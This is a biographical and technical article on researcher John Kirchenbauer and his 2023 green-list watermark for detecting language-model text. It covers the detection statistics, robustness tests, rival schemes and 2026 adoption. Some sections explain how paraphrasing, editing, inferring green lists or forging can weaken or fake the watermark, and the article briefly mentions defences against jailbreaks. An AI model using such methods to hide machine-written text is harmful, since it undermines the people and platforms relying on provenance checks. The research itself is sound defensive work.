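# John Kirchenbauer: career and research on watermarking language models

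## Education, career and collaborators

John Kirchenbauer is a machine learning researcher who studies language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. He is the first author of a 2023 paper on a method for marking such text so that software can later recognise it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. He did his doctoral research in Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland. The Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, now lists him as a Vector Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellow.

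A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one, not always the most likely. In an example from Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word might have a 55% chance of being "overcast", with "grey" and other words sharing the rest. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in such choices, or in a generated image. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a signal that people cannot see but an algorithm can detect in a short run of tokens.

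### Education and first research

Kirchenbauer's department biography at Maryland lists a diploma in violin from Oberlin College and Conservatory of Music in 2017, followed by a BS and an MS in computer science from Washington University in St. Louis, both in 2020. The Org, an online directory of companies and their staff, adds a BA from Oberlin and gives the subject of the master's degree as machine learning and data mining. It also lists two undated jobs that his own biographies omit, one in natural language processing (software that handles human language) at a company called Capacity and one building data pipelines at the bank Capital One.

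Before his doctorate, Kirchenbauer was a research engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Org, he worked there on robustness, scalability and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how far one can trust a model's stated confidence. He wrote a paper on uncertainty quantification with two colleagues from the institute.

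Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022), in *What is Your Metric Telling You?*, studied the calibration of classifiers. A classifier sorts inputs into classes and assigns a probability to each class. It is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the images it labels "cat" with 80% confidence should show cats. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It normally considers only the class that the model ranks first.

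The three authors objected that people also use classifiers in other ways. For instance, a doctor who wants to rule out a rare disease needs a 2% probability to mean 2%, even though the disease is almost never the top prediction. The researchers derived versions of the error measure for several such uses, then used them to test common networks and calibration techniques. The top-class measure missed errors that mattered for other uses, and many of the techniques improved calibration on some versions of the measure but not on others.

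### Doctoral work at Maryland

Kirchenbauer arrived at Maryland in September 2021, according to The Org, the only source that gives a date. Other records are consistent with it. The announcement of his thesis defence, for *Enhancing Trust and Transparency in Language Model Development and Deployment* (2026), describes him as a fifth-year student in May 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists a 2021 workshop paper by Kirchenbauer, Goldstein and six others.

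Kirchenbauer's supervisor, Goldstein, holds an endowed chair in computer science. The University of Maryland describes his research as combining machine learning and optimisation (finding the best values for many variables at once), with applications in computer vision and signal processing. He received his doctorate in mathematics from UCLA in 2010 and held research posts at Rice and Stanford before joining Maryland. According to the notes for TWIML AI's *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein* (2023), The New Yorker covered his "invisibility cloaks", clothing that object-detection software doesn't detect. His university biography doesn't mention language models, although, judging from Kirchenbauer's publications, they had become a large part of the group's work by 2023. The group has since worked on training language models on supercomputers, improving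 their arithmetic and reducing the memory needed for training.

Kirchenbauer's first papers in the group were about graphs, data made up of points and the links between them, such as a social network. The 2021 workshop paper examined what happens when a model is applied to graphs that differ from those in its training data. GOAT, a 2023 paper with Kezhi Kong as first author, adapted the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, to very large graphs.

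Kirchenbauer moved towards language in 2022 with a study of vocabulary replacement, on which he credits Neel Jain and himself as equal first authors. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Replacing a trained model's vocabulary, perhaps to suit another language, requires embeddings for the new tokens, and the study covered ways to supply them. The watermark of January 2023 also works on the vocabulary, by favouring some tokens over others at each step.

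According to The Org, Kirchenbauer held a residency for doctoral students at X, Alphabet's research laboratory, at some point during these years and worked there on large language models. No second source confirms the residency, but there is good evidence that he worked with people at X. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024), a study of how a model's performance depends on its training data, has two co-authors from the laboratory, Garrett Honke and David Andre, and Honke shares first authorship. The team ran its largest experiments on a search system whose details it kept proprietary, which would be unusual for a purely academic project. The paper lists only Maryland as Kirchenbauer's affiliation.

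### The thesis and the move to Toronto

Kirchenbauer was due to defend his thesis on 6 May 2026. The thesis covers the watermark and later studies of what language models retain from their training data. Its last part combines the two, using watermarks to help determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular text.

Goldstein chaired the examining committee. Jennifer Golbeck was the dean's representative, and the other members were Hal Daumé, Furong Huang and Daphne Ippolito. Huang co-wrote two papers with Kirchenbauer, the 2021 graph paper and a 2025 paper on connecting image encoders to language models. Ippolito, who had posts at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind in 2024, worked with him on LMD3 and on a later dataset for studying memorisation, in which a model stores training text closely enough to reproduce it.

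After his doctorate, Kirchenbauer planned to do a postdoc with Colin Raffel at the Vector Institute. The institute's list of fellows includes him but does not name a supervisor. Raffel is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and an associate research director at Vector. His lab works on ways for scattered groups to build a model together, cheaper training methods, and the risks of large models. He asks prospective postdocs to apply through Vector's fellowship programme, and wants experienced researchers to lead projects and work with his students.

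The two men had already been co-authors on the Common Pile, a 2025 collection of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Raffel had also worked on a question close to Kirchenbauer's. In 2023 he and four colleagues showed that language models struggle with facts that rarely appear in their training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite this result in LMD3 as a forerunner of their own study.

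### Collaborators

Goldstein is an author of all 14 of Kirchenbauer's papers in ML Anthology, which has 17 entries for them because it lists workshop and conference versions separately. The computer science bibliography dblp, which includes preprints, lists 23 works by Kirchenbauer up to January 2026, and Goldstein is an author of all of them except the calibration paper.

Kirchenbauer is the first author of five of those 23 papers: the calibration paper, the watermark paper, the follow-up on whether the watermark survives editing, LMD3 and the memorisation dataset. All five concern what a user can safely conclude from a model's output, or where that output came from. They are a better guide to his own interests than the full list, which also includes work on optimisers, image encoders and methods for handling very long inputs.

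Jonas Geiping co-wrote eight of Kirchenbauer's 14 papers in ML Anthology, more than anyone but Goldstein. He was at Maryland for the first watermark paper, and by May 2024 he had moved to the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He and Kirchenbauer were equal first authors on that paper and the editing study. In 2025 Geiping led work on a model that can run some of its layers repeatedly to do extra computation before it writes a token.

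Yuxin Wen, a co-author on seven papers, also worked on the watermark paper at Maryland. Wen was first author of Tree-Ring Watermarks, which applies the idea to images from diffusion models, programs that produce a picture by gradually removing noise. Wen and Jain also led a project on finding effective prompts by automatic search instead of writing them by hand.

Jain co-wrote five of the papers on Kirchenbauer's list. He was first author of the vocabulary study and of the paper on NEFTune, a method that adds random noise to a model's embeddings while it is being trained to follow instructions. He also led a 2023 study, with Kirchenbauer among nine co-authors, of simple defences against attacks on "aligned" models, which their developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. That study is the closest work on the list to AI safety in the narrow sense of stopping a model from doing harm.

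Micah Goldblum, who also coauthored five papers with Kirchenbauer, worked with him earlier than the others did, starting with the 2021 graph paper. In November 2025 he was the last-named author, usually a senior researcher, on their paper about adding repeated layers to existing models. Abhinav Bhatele also coauthored five papers with Kirchenbauer, all from 2024 or later. He, Kirchenbauer and others also published open-source software for training language models on supercomputers.

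### Stated motive and public remarks

On his home page, Kirchenbauer writes that trying to teach machines language, "and sometimes failing", is a good way to learn what general intelligence is made of. He considers it among the field's most pressing questions whether recent progress in language models comes from "web-scale memorization in parameter space", meaning the storage of vast amounts of internet text in a model's parameters, or from something comparable to reasoning. This matters in practice because a model that passes an exam by recalling stored answers may well fail a new one.

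His best-known work, the watermark, does not address that question. Kirchenbauer says his research on telling human from machine writing, which he places in the first part of his doctorate, responded to a problem that arrived "all of a sudden". LMD3 is much closer to his stated motive. He and his co-authors asked whether a model does better on a test question when its training data contained more text similar to that question.

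By 2026 Kirchenbauer was describing this interest more modestly. In the biography accompanying his defence announcement, he says he has long wanted to understand how a generative model's training data affects its behaviour, and he no longer contrasts memorising with reasoning. The new wording may only reflect the occasion, but the question it describes is easier to study experimentally. A researcher can add text to a training set and measure what changes, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a model is reasoning rather than recalling.

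Kirchenbauer's remarks to the press stay close to the technical work. "Right now, it's the Wild West," he told MIT Technology Review in January 2023, in a story on detecting machine-written text. infoDOCKET's *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written by an AI* (2023) reprints extracts from the story. Kirchenbauer hoped that watermarks would give people trying to detect such text an edge, and said his team could adapt its tool to any language model that predicts the next word. On the TWIML AI podcast two months later, Goldstein discussed the political and economic incentives for adopting watermarks.

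Kirchenbauer does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it. Neither subject comes up in his biographies. His thesis abstract cites disputes over intellectual property and model training as a reason to build better tests of what a training set contained, but it does not take a side. In the conclusion of LMD3, however, he and his colleagues urge other researchers to insist that developers release enough detail to reconstruct a model's full training data before anyone accepts the model as a genuine scientific artefact. They acknowledge that such access is increasingly rare and blame the field's current norms.

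## The 2023 watermark for language models

### The problem

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks students were handing in essays it had written. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and four Maryland colleagues released their watermark paper. They were worried about cheating, fake news and bots in election campaigns. They also wanted developers who train new models on text from the web to be able to find and leave out machine-written text, which is often worse training material than human writing.

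There were already detectors that looked for statistical differences between a model's writing and a person's, such as unusually even predictability from sentence to sentence, but those differences shrink as models improve. OpenAI's detector recognised only about half of the AI-written samples in the company's tests, according to The New York Times' *How ChatGPT Could Embed a ‘Watermark’ in the Text It Generates*. Detectors can also mistake a person's writing for a model's, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought non-native speakers were especially at risk of this. A watermark deliberately adds a difference between the two kinds of writing. In a paper reading hosted by the AI company Arize, Kirchenbauer said the aim was to "preserve a gap between human and model distributions" as models get more fluent.

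The team wanted a detector that anyone could run without access to the model, so that a social network, for example, could check posts cheaply and without the developer's help. The watermark had to work with existing models without retraining them. It had to be detectable from only a portion of the generated text, and impossible to remove without changing a large fraction of the tokens. The detector also had to give a rigorous measure of confidence, which ordinary detectors generally can't.

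### Green lists and red lists

The method changes only the last stage of generation, where the model's scores become a choice of token. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far. The model gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score called a logit.
2. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
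3. It uses that number as the seed, or starting point, of a random number generator.
4. With the generator, it splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
5. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
6. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

The first version of the paper called these the "whitelist" and the "blacklist", and a few instances survive in later versions.

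The colours have nothing to do with meaning. In Goldstein's example in TRAILS's *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written By AI*, "flower" is green and "orchid" is red after the word "beautiful", but the colours could be reversed after a different word. Kirchenbauer called the green tokens "good choices" in the Arize reading, but they are good only in the sense that the software favours them.

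The conversion in step 6 raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding δ to a logit therefore multiplies that token's result by e^δ before the division, a factor of about 7.4 when δ = 2. If there are only two possible tokens, one green and one red, and they start out equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start from a cruder version, the hard rule, which puts half the vocabulary on a red list and bans those tokens. This watermark is very easy to detect. A person who doesn't know which tokens are red has a one in two chance of avoiding them at each token, so the chance of avoiding them for 16 tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536. But the rule causes problems when a word has only one sensible successor. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and if "Obama" is on the red list, the model has to write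 something else.

The soft rule, the version with δ, mostly avoids this. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% and every other candidate is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "Obama" falls only to about 99.3%. The model still writes the right name, but that token adds no evidence of the watermark.

### The test

To check a text, the detector needs the hash function, the random number generator, the value of γ and the model's tokenizer, but not the model itself or the prompt. For each token, it rebuilds the green list from the preceding token and records whether the current token is on it.

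In unmarked text, each token should be green with probability γ. Out of T tokens, that gives γT green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the detector counts G green tokens, the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the average:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The paper opens with an example from OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. The prompt was the paper's paragraph on the properties a watermark should have, and the model continued it with a watermark of γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Of the continuation's 36 tokens, 28 were green, whereas unmarked text of that length should have 9. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so the z-score is (28 − 9)/2.6, or about 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4). An unmarked continuation of the same prompt scored 0.31.

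"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives the probability of such a count arising by chance as 6 in 100 trillion. That figure relies on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation so far from the average. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives roughly 5 in 100 billion, nearly a thousand times larger but still negligible.

In their experiments, Kirchenbauer and his colleagues flagged a text when z exceeded 4. In theory, this threshold wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Whether that is low enough depends on the use. A platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 30, and would probably want a higher threshold before it punished anyone.

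The theory also assumes that tokens are roughly independent, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that repeats the name often could get a high score without any watermark. The remedy is to count each repeated pair only once. One of the paper's samples suggests how large the effect can be. A watermarked continuation of a restaurant listing got stuck repeating "Haley's, 77" and scored above 11, although the text was among the most predictable in the set.

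Because δ does not appear in the formula, a developer can change the watermark's strength without changing the detector. For instance, the developer could use a weaker watermark for code than for prose, or turn the watermark on only for suspicious users.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

The watermark can only influence text where the model has more than one plausible next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of text that leaves little choice, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. After the first few tokens the rest is nearly fixed, so a person and a model would write the same thing, and forcing green tokens into it would spoil it. Such text has low entropy, meaning that the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens rather than spread over many.

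The authors measure it with a variant they call spike entropy. If the model gives token k the probability p_k, the spike entropy is

S = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

where m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is lowest, at 1/(1 + m), when a single token has all the probability, and comes close to 1 when many tokens share it evenly. Writing α for e^δ, they prove that a marked text of T tokens with average spike entropy S will on average contain at least this many green tokens:

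T × S × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the last fraction is 0.88 and S can range from about 0.57 to 1. When S is 1, 88% of the tokens should be green. When S is about 0.57, only 50% should be green (0.88 × 0.57), which is the same share expected in unmarked text, so the watermark can't be detected.

### The first experiments

The main test used OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from the same family, with 1.3 billion parameters. The team took news-like texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, cut off the end of each and had the model write a new ending of about 200 tokens. They collected about 500 marked endings with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A 200-token text needs about 128 green tokens to reach z = 4. The predicted average was at least 142 green tokens, and the measured average was 159.5. The detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts.

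The texts the detector missed were mostly low in entropy. When the researchers set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all of the remaining 375. In one miss, the model had continued a sports interview by reproducing the original article almost word for word, and the text had a spike entropy of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.13. It's debatable whether this counts as a failure, since a person had written the words. Another miss was a hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format.

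In the main results, the detector flagged none of the about 500 human-written texts as watermarked. This sample is too small to confirm the theoretical error rate of 3 in 100,000, because zero errors in about 500 texts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%.

To judge quality, the team used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the larger OPT-2.7B. Lower means more predictable. The published version, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, has the following results for ordinary sampling:

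| δ | γ | Marked texts detected at z = 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 10.7 |

According to the abstract, the watermark has "negligible impact on text quality". At δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, perplexity rises by about a fifth, which seems a modest increase but not quite a negligible one. At δ = 5 it roughly doubles, while detection improves very little. Perplexity is also only a stand-in for quality. The text that repeated "Haley's, 77" had a perplexity of 1.48, far better than the average for good prose.

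The loss of text quality almost disappears with beam search, in which the software keeps several continuations and picks the one with the best overall score. This lets it look for phrasings that are both likely and green. With eight continuations, perplexity was about 1.2 with or without the δ = 2 watermark. *Three Methods for Detecting Generated Text*, a summary on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, reported that the watermark had little effect, with perplexities of 1.210 and 1.195. Those numbers match the beam search results, which are the most favourable to the method.

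### Scott Aaronson's scheme

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working on the same problem while on leave at OpenAI. He described his approach in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, two months before the Maryland paper. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite the lecture and say they hope to compare the methods once more details are public.

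Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random draw that normally picks each token with a function that uses a secret key. The function assigns a score to every short run of tokens, and the picks favour high scores. In the simplest case, where several tokens are equally likely, the software takes the one with the highest score. The choice looks random without the key, but someone who has it can add up the scores and see that the total is higher than chance would explain. In a prototype by OpenAI's Hendrik Kirchner, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal, but the company never deployed the scheme.

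In late 2025, Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that his method does not degrade the output at all, because it does not change the probabilities. The green list does change them, so after "beautiful", a model with a fixed hash function would favour "flower" in every conversation. But *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, criticizes both methods for systematically biasing what a model writes. The criticism has some merit in Aaronson's case too, because with a fixed key the same preceding words always lead to the same pick, even if each pick looks random on its own. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness for anyone who did not want fully deterministic text, though this would weaken the watermark.

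The two schemes also differ in who can run the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed theirs so that the detector could be public, while Aaronson preferred to keep the key secret. He told AXRP that with a public key, a cheat could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a rival could write something vile and mark it as OpenAI's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a private mode, in which a secret key determines the lists and outsiders must send their texts to the developer for checking.

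The green lists are harder to keep secret if each depends on only one previous token, because an attacker could submit many texts and work out which tokens are green after common words. Basing each list on several previous tokens makes this much harder, but it also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one token changes the list for every later token that depends on it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using two or three previous tokens for the basic private version. Aaronson was using runs of five tokens in April 2023. His rule of thumb was to make the runs as long as possible, to keep the pattern hidden, but shorter than K if you expect someone to change one word in every K.

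### Reception and use

Heikkilä (2023) covered the work for MIT Technology Review on 27 January in *A watermark for chatbots can spot text written by an AI*, which included Kirchenbauer's "Wild West" remark. The article, which the website Human Progress reposted, also quoted Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, who was not involved in the research. She called the findings promising and timely, but said it was unclear how they would apply to models such as ChatGPT, which was larger than the one tested.

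Goldstein told the magazine that someone would have to change about half the words in a passage to remove the watermark. The paper's estimate is a quarter or more. The two figures are roughly consistent, since the lower one assumes an attacker who knows the lists and always picks the most damaging replacement. However, both are calculated from the hard rule, and the soft version may take fewer changes to remove because it starts with fewer green tokens. According to the article, a model's creators must also build in the watermark "right from the beginning". That is a little misleading, because a developer can add it to a finished model without retraining. The developer must still choose to use it, though, and the test cannot detect text from a model without it.

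In the Arize reading, Kirchenbauer said that text from a person or an unmarked model is "basically half green and half red", while marked text has "a surprising number of greens". He said the detector needs about fifty words to bring the odds of a chance result down to between one in ten thousand and one in a million. The paper claims detection from as few as 25 tokens, but fifty words is more realistic for the main experiment's settings, where about 80% of tokens were green. At that rate, an average text reaches z = 4 after about 45 tokens.

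In July 2023 the paper won one of six Outstanding Paper Awards at ICML, from a shortlist of 32. According to ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*, the five-member committee found the method "simple and novel" and praised its theoretical analysis and experiments. The committee also expected the paper to have a significant impact because machine-written text had become hard to detect and audit.

The team released its code on GitHub, and a live demonstration was running on Hugging Face's site by mid-March. Among the first outside users were the Stanford researchers who had built Alpaca, a model that follows instructions. FastML's *spamgpt watermarking large language models* quotes their announcement that they marked all the model's outputs with the Maryland method. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) records that the group soon took Alpaca's public demo down because of hosting costs and weak content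 filters.

Researchers have continued to build on the method and compare other watermarks with it. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) combines it with other signals and includes it in every comparison. The paper also describes a variant by Zhao and colleagues that uses one fixed green list instead of making a new one at each step. By autumn 2025, the scheme was being taught at the University of California, San Diego, where Wang covered it alongside Zhao's version in *Lecture 14 Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)* (2025).

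## Whether the watermark survives editing and rewriting

The first experiments mostly tested text as the model wrote it. In practice, people edit such text, paste parts of it into their own work or ask another model to reword it. In June 2023 the Maryland group released a study of how these changes affect the watermark, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which later appeared at ICLR 2024. The group had other language models rewrite marked text, paid people to rewrite it, and hid pieces of it in longer documents written by people.

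Kirchenbauer and his colleagues assumed that the user knows about the watermark but not how the software chooses the green list. Most of the marked text came from the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, and δ was 2.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Before any editing, the watermark's AUC was above 0.999.

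### Rewriting by another model

The team paraphrased the text with GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. The January paper had tried only a much weaker model. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.85 with about 200 tokens of text and above 0.9 with 600.

The result for 600 tokens is less certain than it looks because relatively few rewritten texts were still long enough to test at that length. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long texts, often shortening 600 tokens to about 300, while Dipper returned about 500.

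AUC also does not determine how many marked texts a detector would catch at a low false positive rate. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 catches only about 20% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the marked texts' scores vary twice as widely, it catches about 50%. Either rate would be useful for estimating how much machine-written text is on a website, but most marked essays could still go undetected by a teacher.

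### Why the signal survives

In the basic scheme, a token's colour depends on the token before it. If a paraphrase keeps two neighbouring tokens together, the second keeps its colour. Names, technical terms and stock phrases often survive, and a long word can contain several tokens. Newly written pairs are green a quarter of the time by chance, but the surviving pairs keep the overall share of green tokens slightly above that.

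A slight excess is enough if the text is long. Suppose the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε) instead of γ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that the average text reaches a z-score of z after this many tokens:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.27. With γ = 0.25, a text with 35% green tokens would reach that score after about 340 tokens. A text with 30% green tokens would need about 1,370, because halving the excess over γ quadruples the text required.

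### Rewriting by people

For the human test, the team recruited 14 graduate students and gave them answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. A watermarked version of Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, had written the answers. The students had to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and approximate length. The team paid all of them, and the best three also won $100 gift certificates. Their versions scored well above the usual threshold for an expert paraphrase on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

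The students weakened the watermark more than either model did. Even so, the detector found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 32% green tokens instead of 25%.

Eight hundred tokens is roughly 600 words, which is a reasonable length for an essay but much longer than most product reviews or social media posts, two of the uses that worried the researchers. A platform could still combine many posts from one suspicious account to reach that length. The students also worked without a detector, so they couldn't check whether they had removed the watermark.

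### Marked passages in longer documents

Pasting a watermarked paragraph into a human-written essay dilutes the signal. If half the tokens in a 150-token passage are green, against an expected quarter, the passage by itself has a z-score of about 7.1. In a 600-token document that is otherwise human-written, the same excess of green tokens gives a z-score of only about 3.5, below the threshold of 4 from the first paper.

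The team's remedy, WinMax, calculates the z-score for every continuous stretch of the document and keeps the highest. In the example, it would find the stretch with the marked passage and recover most of the original score. But testing so many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely, so WinMax needs a higher threshold to keep the same false positive rate.

The paper gives two different results for human-written passages that contain some watermarked text. The introduction reports an AUC above 0.95 for a 600-token passage with 150 watermarked tokens, but the results section reports one below 0.85 for the same length and mix. The figures may refer to different detectors, or to watermarked text in one piece and in several.

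### Comparison with other detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with three other detection methods, using texts that were 1,000 tokens long before editing. DetectGPT relies on the fact that a model tends to assign higher probability to its own text than to slightly altered versions of it. RADAR is a classifier trained to recognise machine-generated text even after paraphrasing. Retrieval requires the developer to store everything its model generates in a database and search it for similar text.

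DetectGPT did worst throughout. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on paraphrased text, presumably because a paraphrase still resembles the stored original. The watermark did better when marked text made up only a quarter or a tenth of a document. As those documents got longer, they resembled the stored text less, and retrieval eventually got worse while WinMax kept improving.

The paper concludes that watermarking was the most reliable approach in the study, which seems fair for mixed documents. But a developer worried mainly about paraphrasing might do at least as well with retrieval, if it were willing to store everything its users generate.

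### The dispute at Maryland

In spring 2023, two other teams in the same department disagreed about whether anyone can reliably detect machine-written text at all. Soheil Feizi's team published a pessimistic result in March, and Furong Huang's team replied in April.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan, Kumar, Feizi and colleagues, starts from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a model's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. It is 0 if the model and people are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

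A detector in effect chooses such a set, namely the texts it flags. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against the false positive rate and taking the area under the curve gives a limit for every detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best detector would catch at most 21% of machine-written texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

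The inequality is a theorem, but there is less evidence for the claim by Feizi's team that detection will get harder as models improve, which is true only if TV falls. The team found that TV fell in small models trained on artificial data and across four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They couldn't calculate TV for real text directly, so they sorted GPT-2's tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Grouping tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the true TV may be much larger and may not have fallen in the same way.

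In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi, Huang and colleagues accept the inequality but apply it to many texts from the same source. Suppose 60% of a model's posts have some feature that appears in only 40% of people's posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and one post is weak evidence. In a hundred posts, a model would average 60 with the feature and a person 40, each with a standard deviation of about 5, so the two counts would rarely overlap. The number of texts needed to tell the sources apart grows in proportion to 1/TV².

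This proves that detection is possible in principle whenever human and machine writing differ at all. The ideal detector in the proof relies on the exact probability that a person would write any given text, which nobody knows, so the proof doesn't provide a working detector. Detection also requires plenty of text from one source, which a platform may have for a suspected bot but a teacher with a single short answer does not.

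The two results are compatible. In the University of Maryland article *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, Feizi's example is a single random sentence, while Huang's team recommends looking at whole paragraphs or documents. The article also presents Huang's view as a case for giving detectors more text to learn from, but her team's theorem is about the amount of text being examined.

Goldstein preferred to watermark the text itself. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, he argued that this makes detection easier and far more accurate because the detector can look for a known pattern. In Feizi's terms, a watermark deliberately raises the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a watermarked model routinely writes 200-token passages that are 80% green, which a person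 would almost never do. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on detector performance can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

The theorem therefore does not prevent anyone from detecting marked text that has not been edited. How much of the watermark survives editing has to be tested, and the reliability study supports Huang's point that more text helps detection. Goldstein acknowledged, though, that companies such as OpenAI would have to cooperate on a standard.

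Researchers have since removed watermarks from text and forged them on text that the watermarked model did not write. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already conceded that a sufficiently motivated attacker could break their watermark. They claimed only that, with a watermark, someone has to make an effort to hide machine-written text, most of which used to be undetectable by default. They were also wary of using it in classrooms, where a false accusation is serious and a correct one does little for a student's learning.

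### An image watermark

Tree-Ring Watermarks, Wen's 2023 project with Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Goldstein, marks the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture. It adds a pattern of concentric rings to the Fourier transform of that noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. To test a picture, the detector runs the model approximately in reverse, estimates the starting noise and looks for the rings. The pattern influences the whole picture, and rings look the same after a rotation, which helps the watermark survive common edits. This detector needs access to the model, unlike the green-list detector.

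### Google's SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every. Its method, SynthID-Text, also uses a key and the preceding tokens to favour some tokens over others, but it adds nothing to the logits. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, often with repeats, and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a keyed function scores the candidates and the higher scorer in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector later recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

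In the version of SynthID-Text that DeepMind calls non-distortionary, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. This makes it closer to Aaronson's scheme than to the green list, which, averaged over keys, shifts some probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. Like the other methods, SynthID-Text leaves little signal in predictable text.

### Text watermarks in 2026

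The EU's AI Act has since pushed other large developers to mark their text. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

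The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code of practical steps for complying. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that roughly 190 companies have committed to the code. A European Commission study (2026) found existing techniques for marking text promising. One of the study's five criteria was whether a single detector could work across providers.

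Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the code and began marking text from its Claude models in August, for users worldwide. The company based its watermark on SynthID-Text, according to Simons (2026) in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. By early December it had extended the watermark to many older models, including Claude Opus 3.

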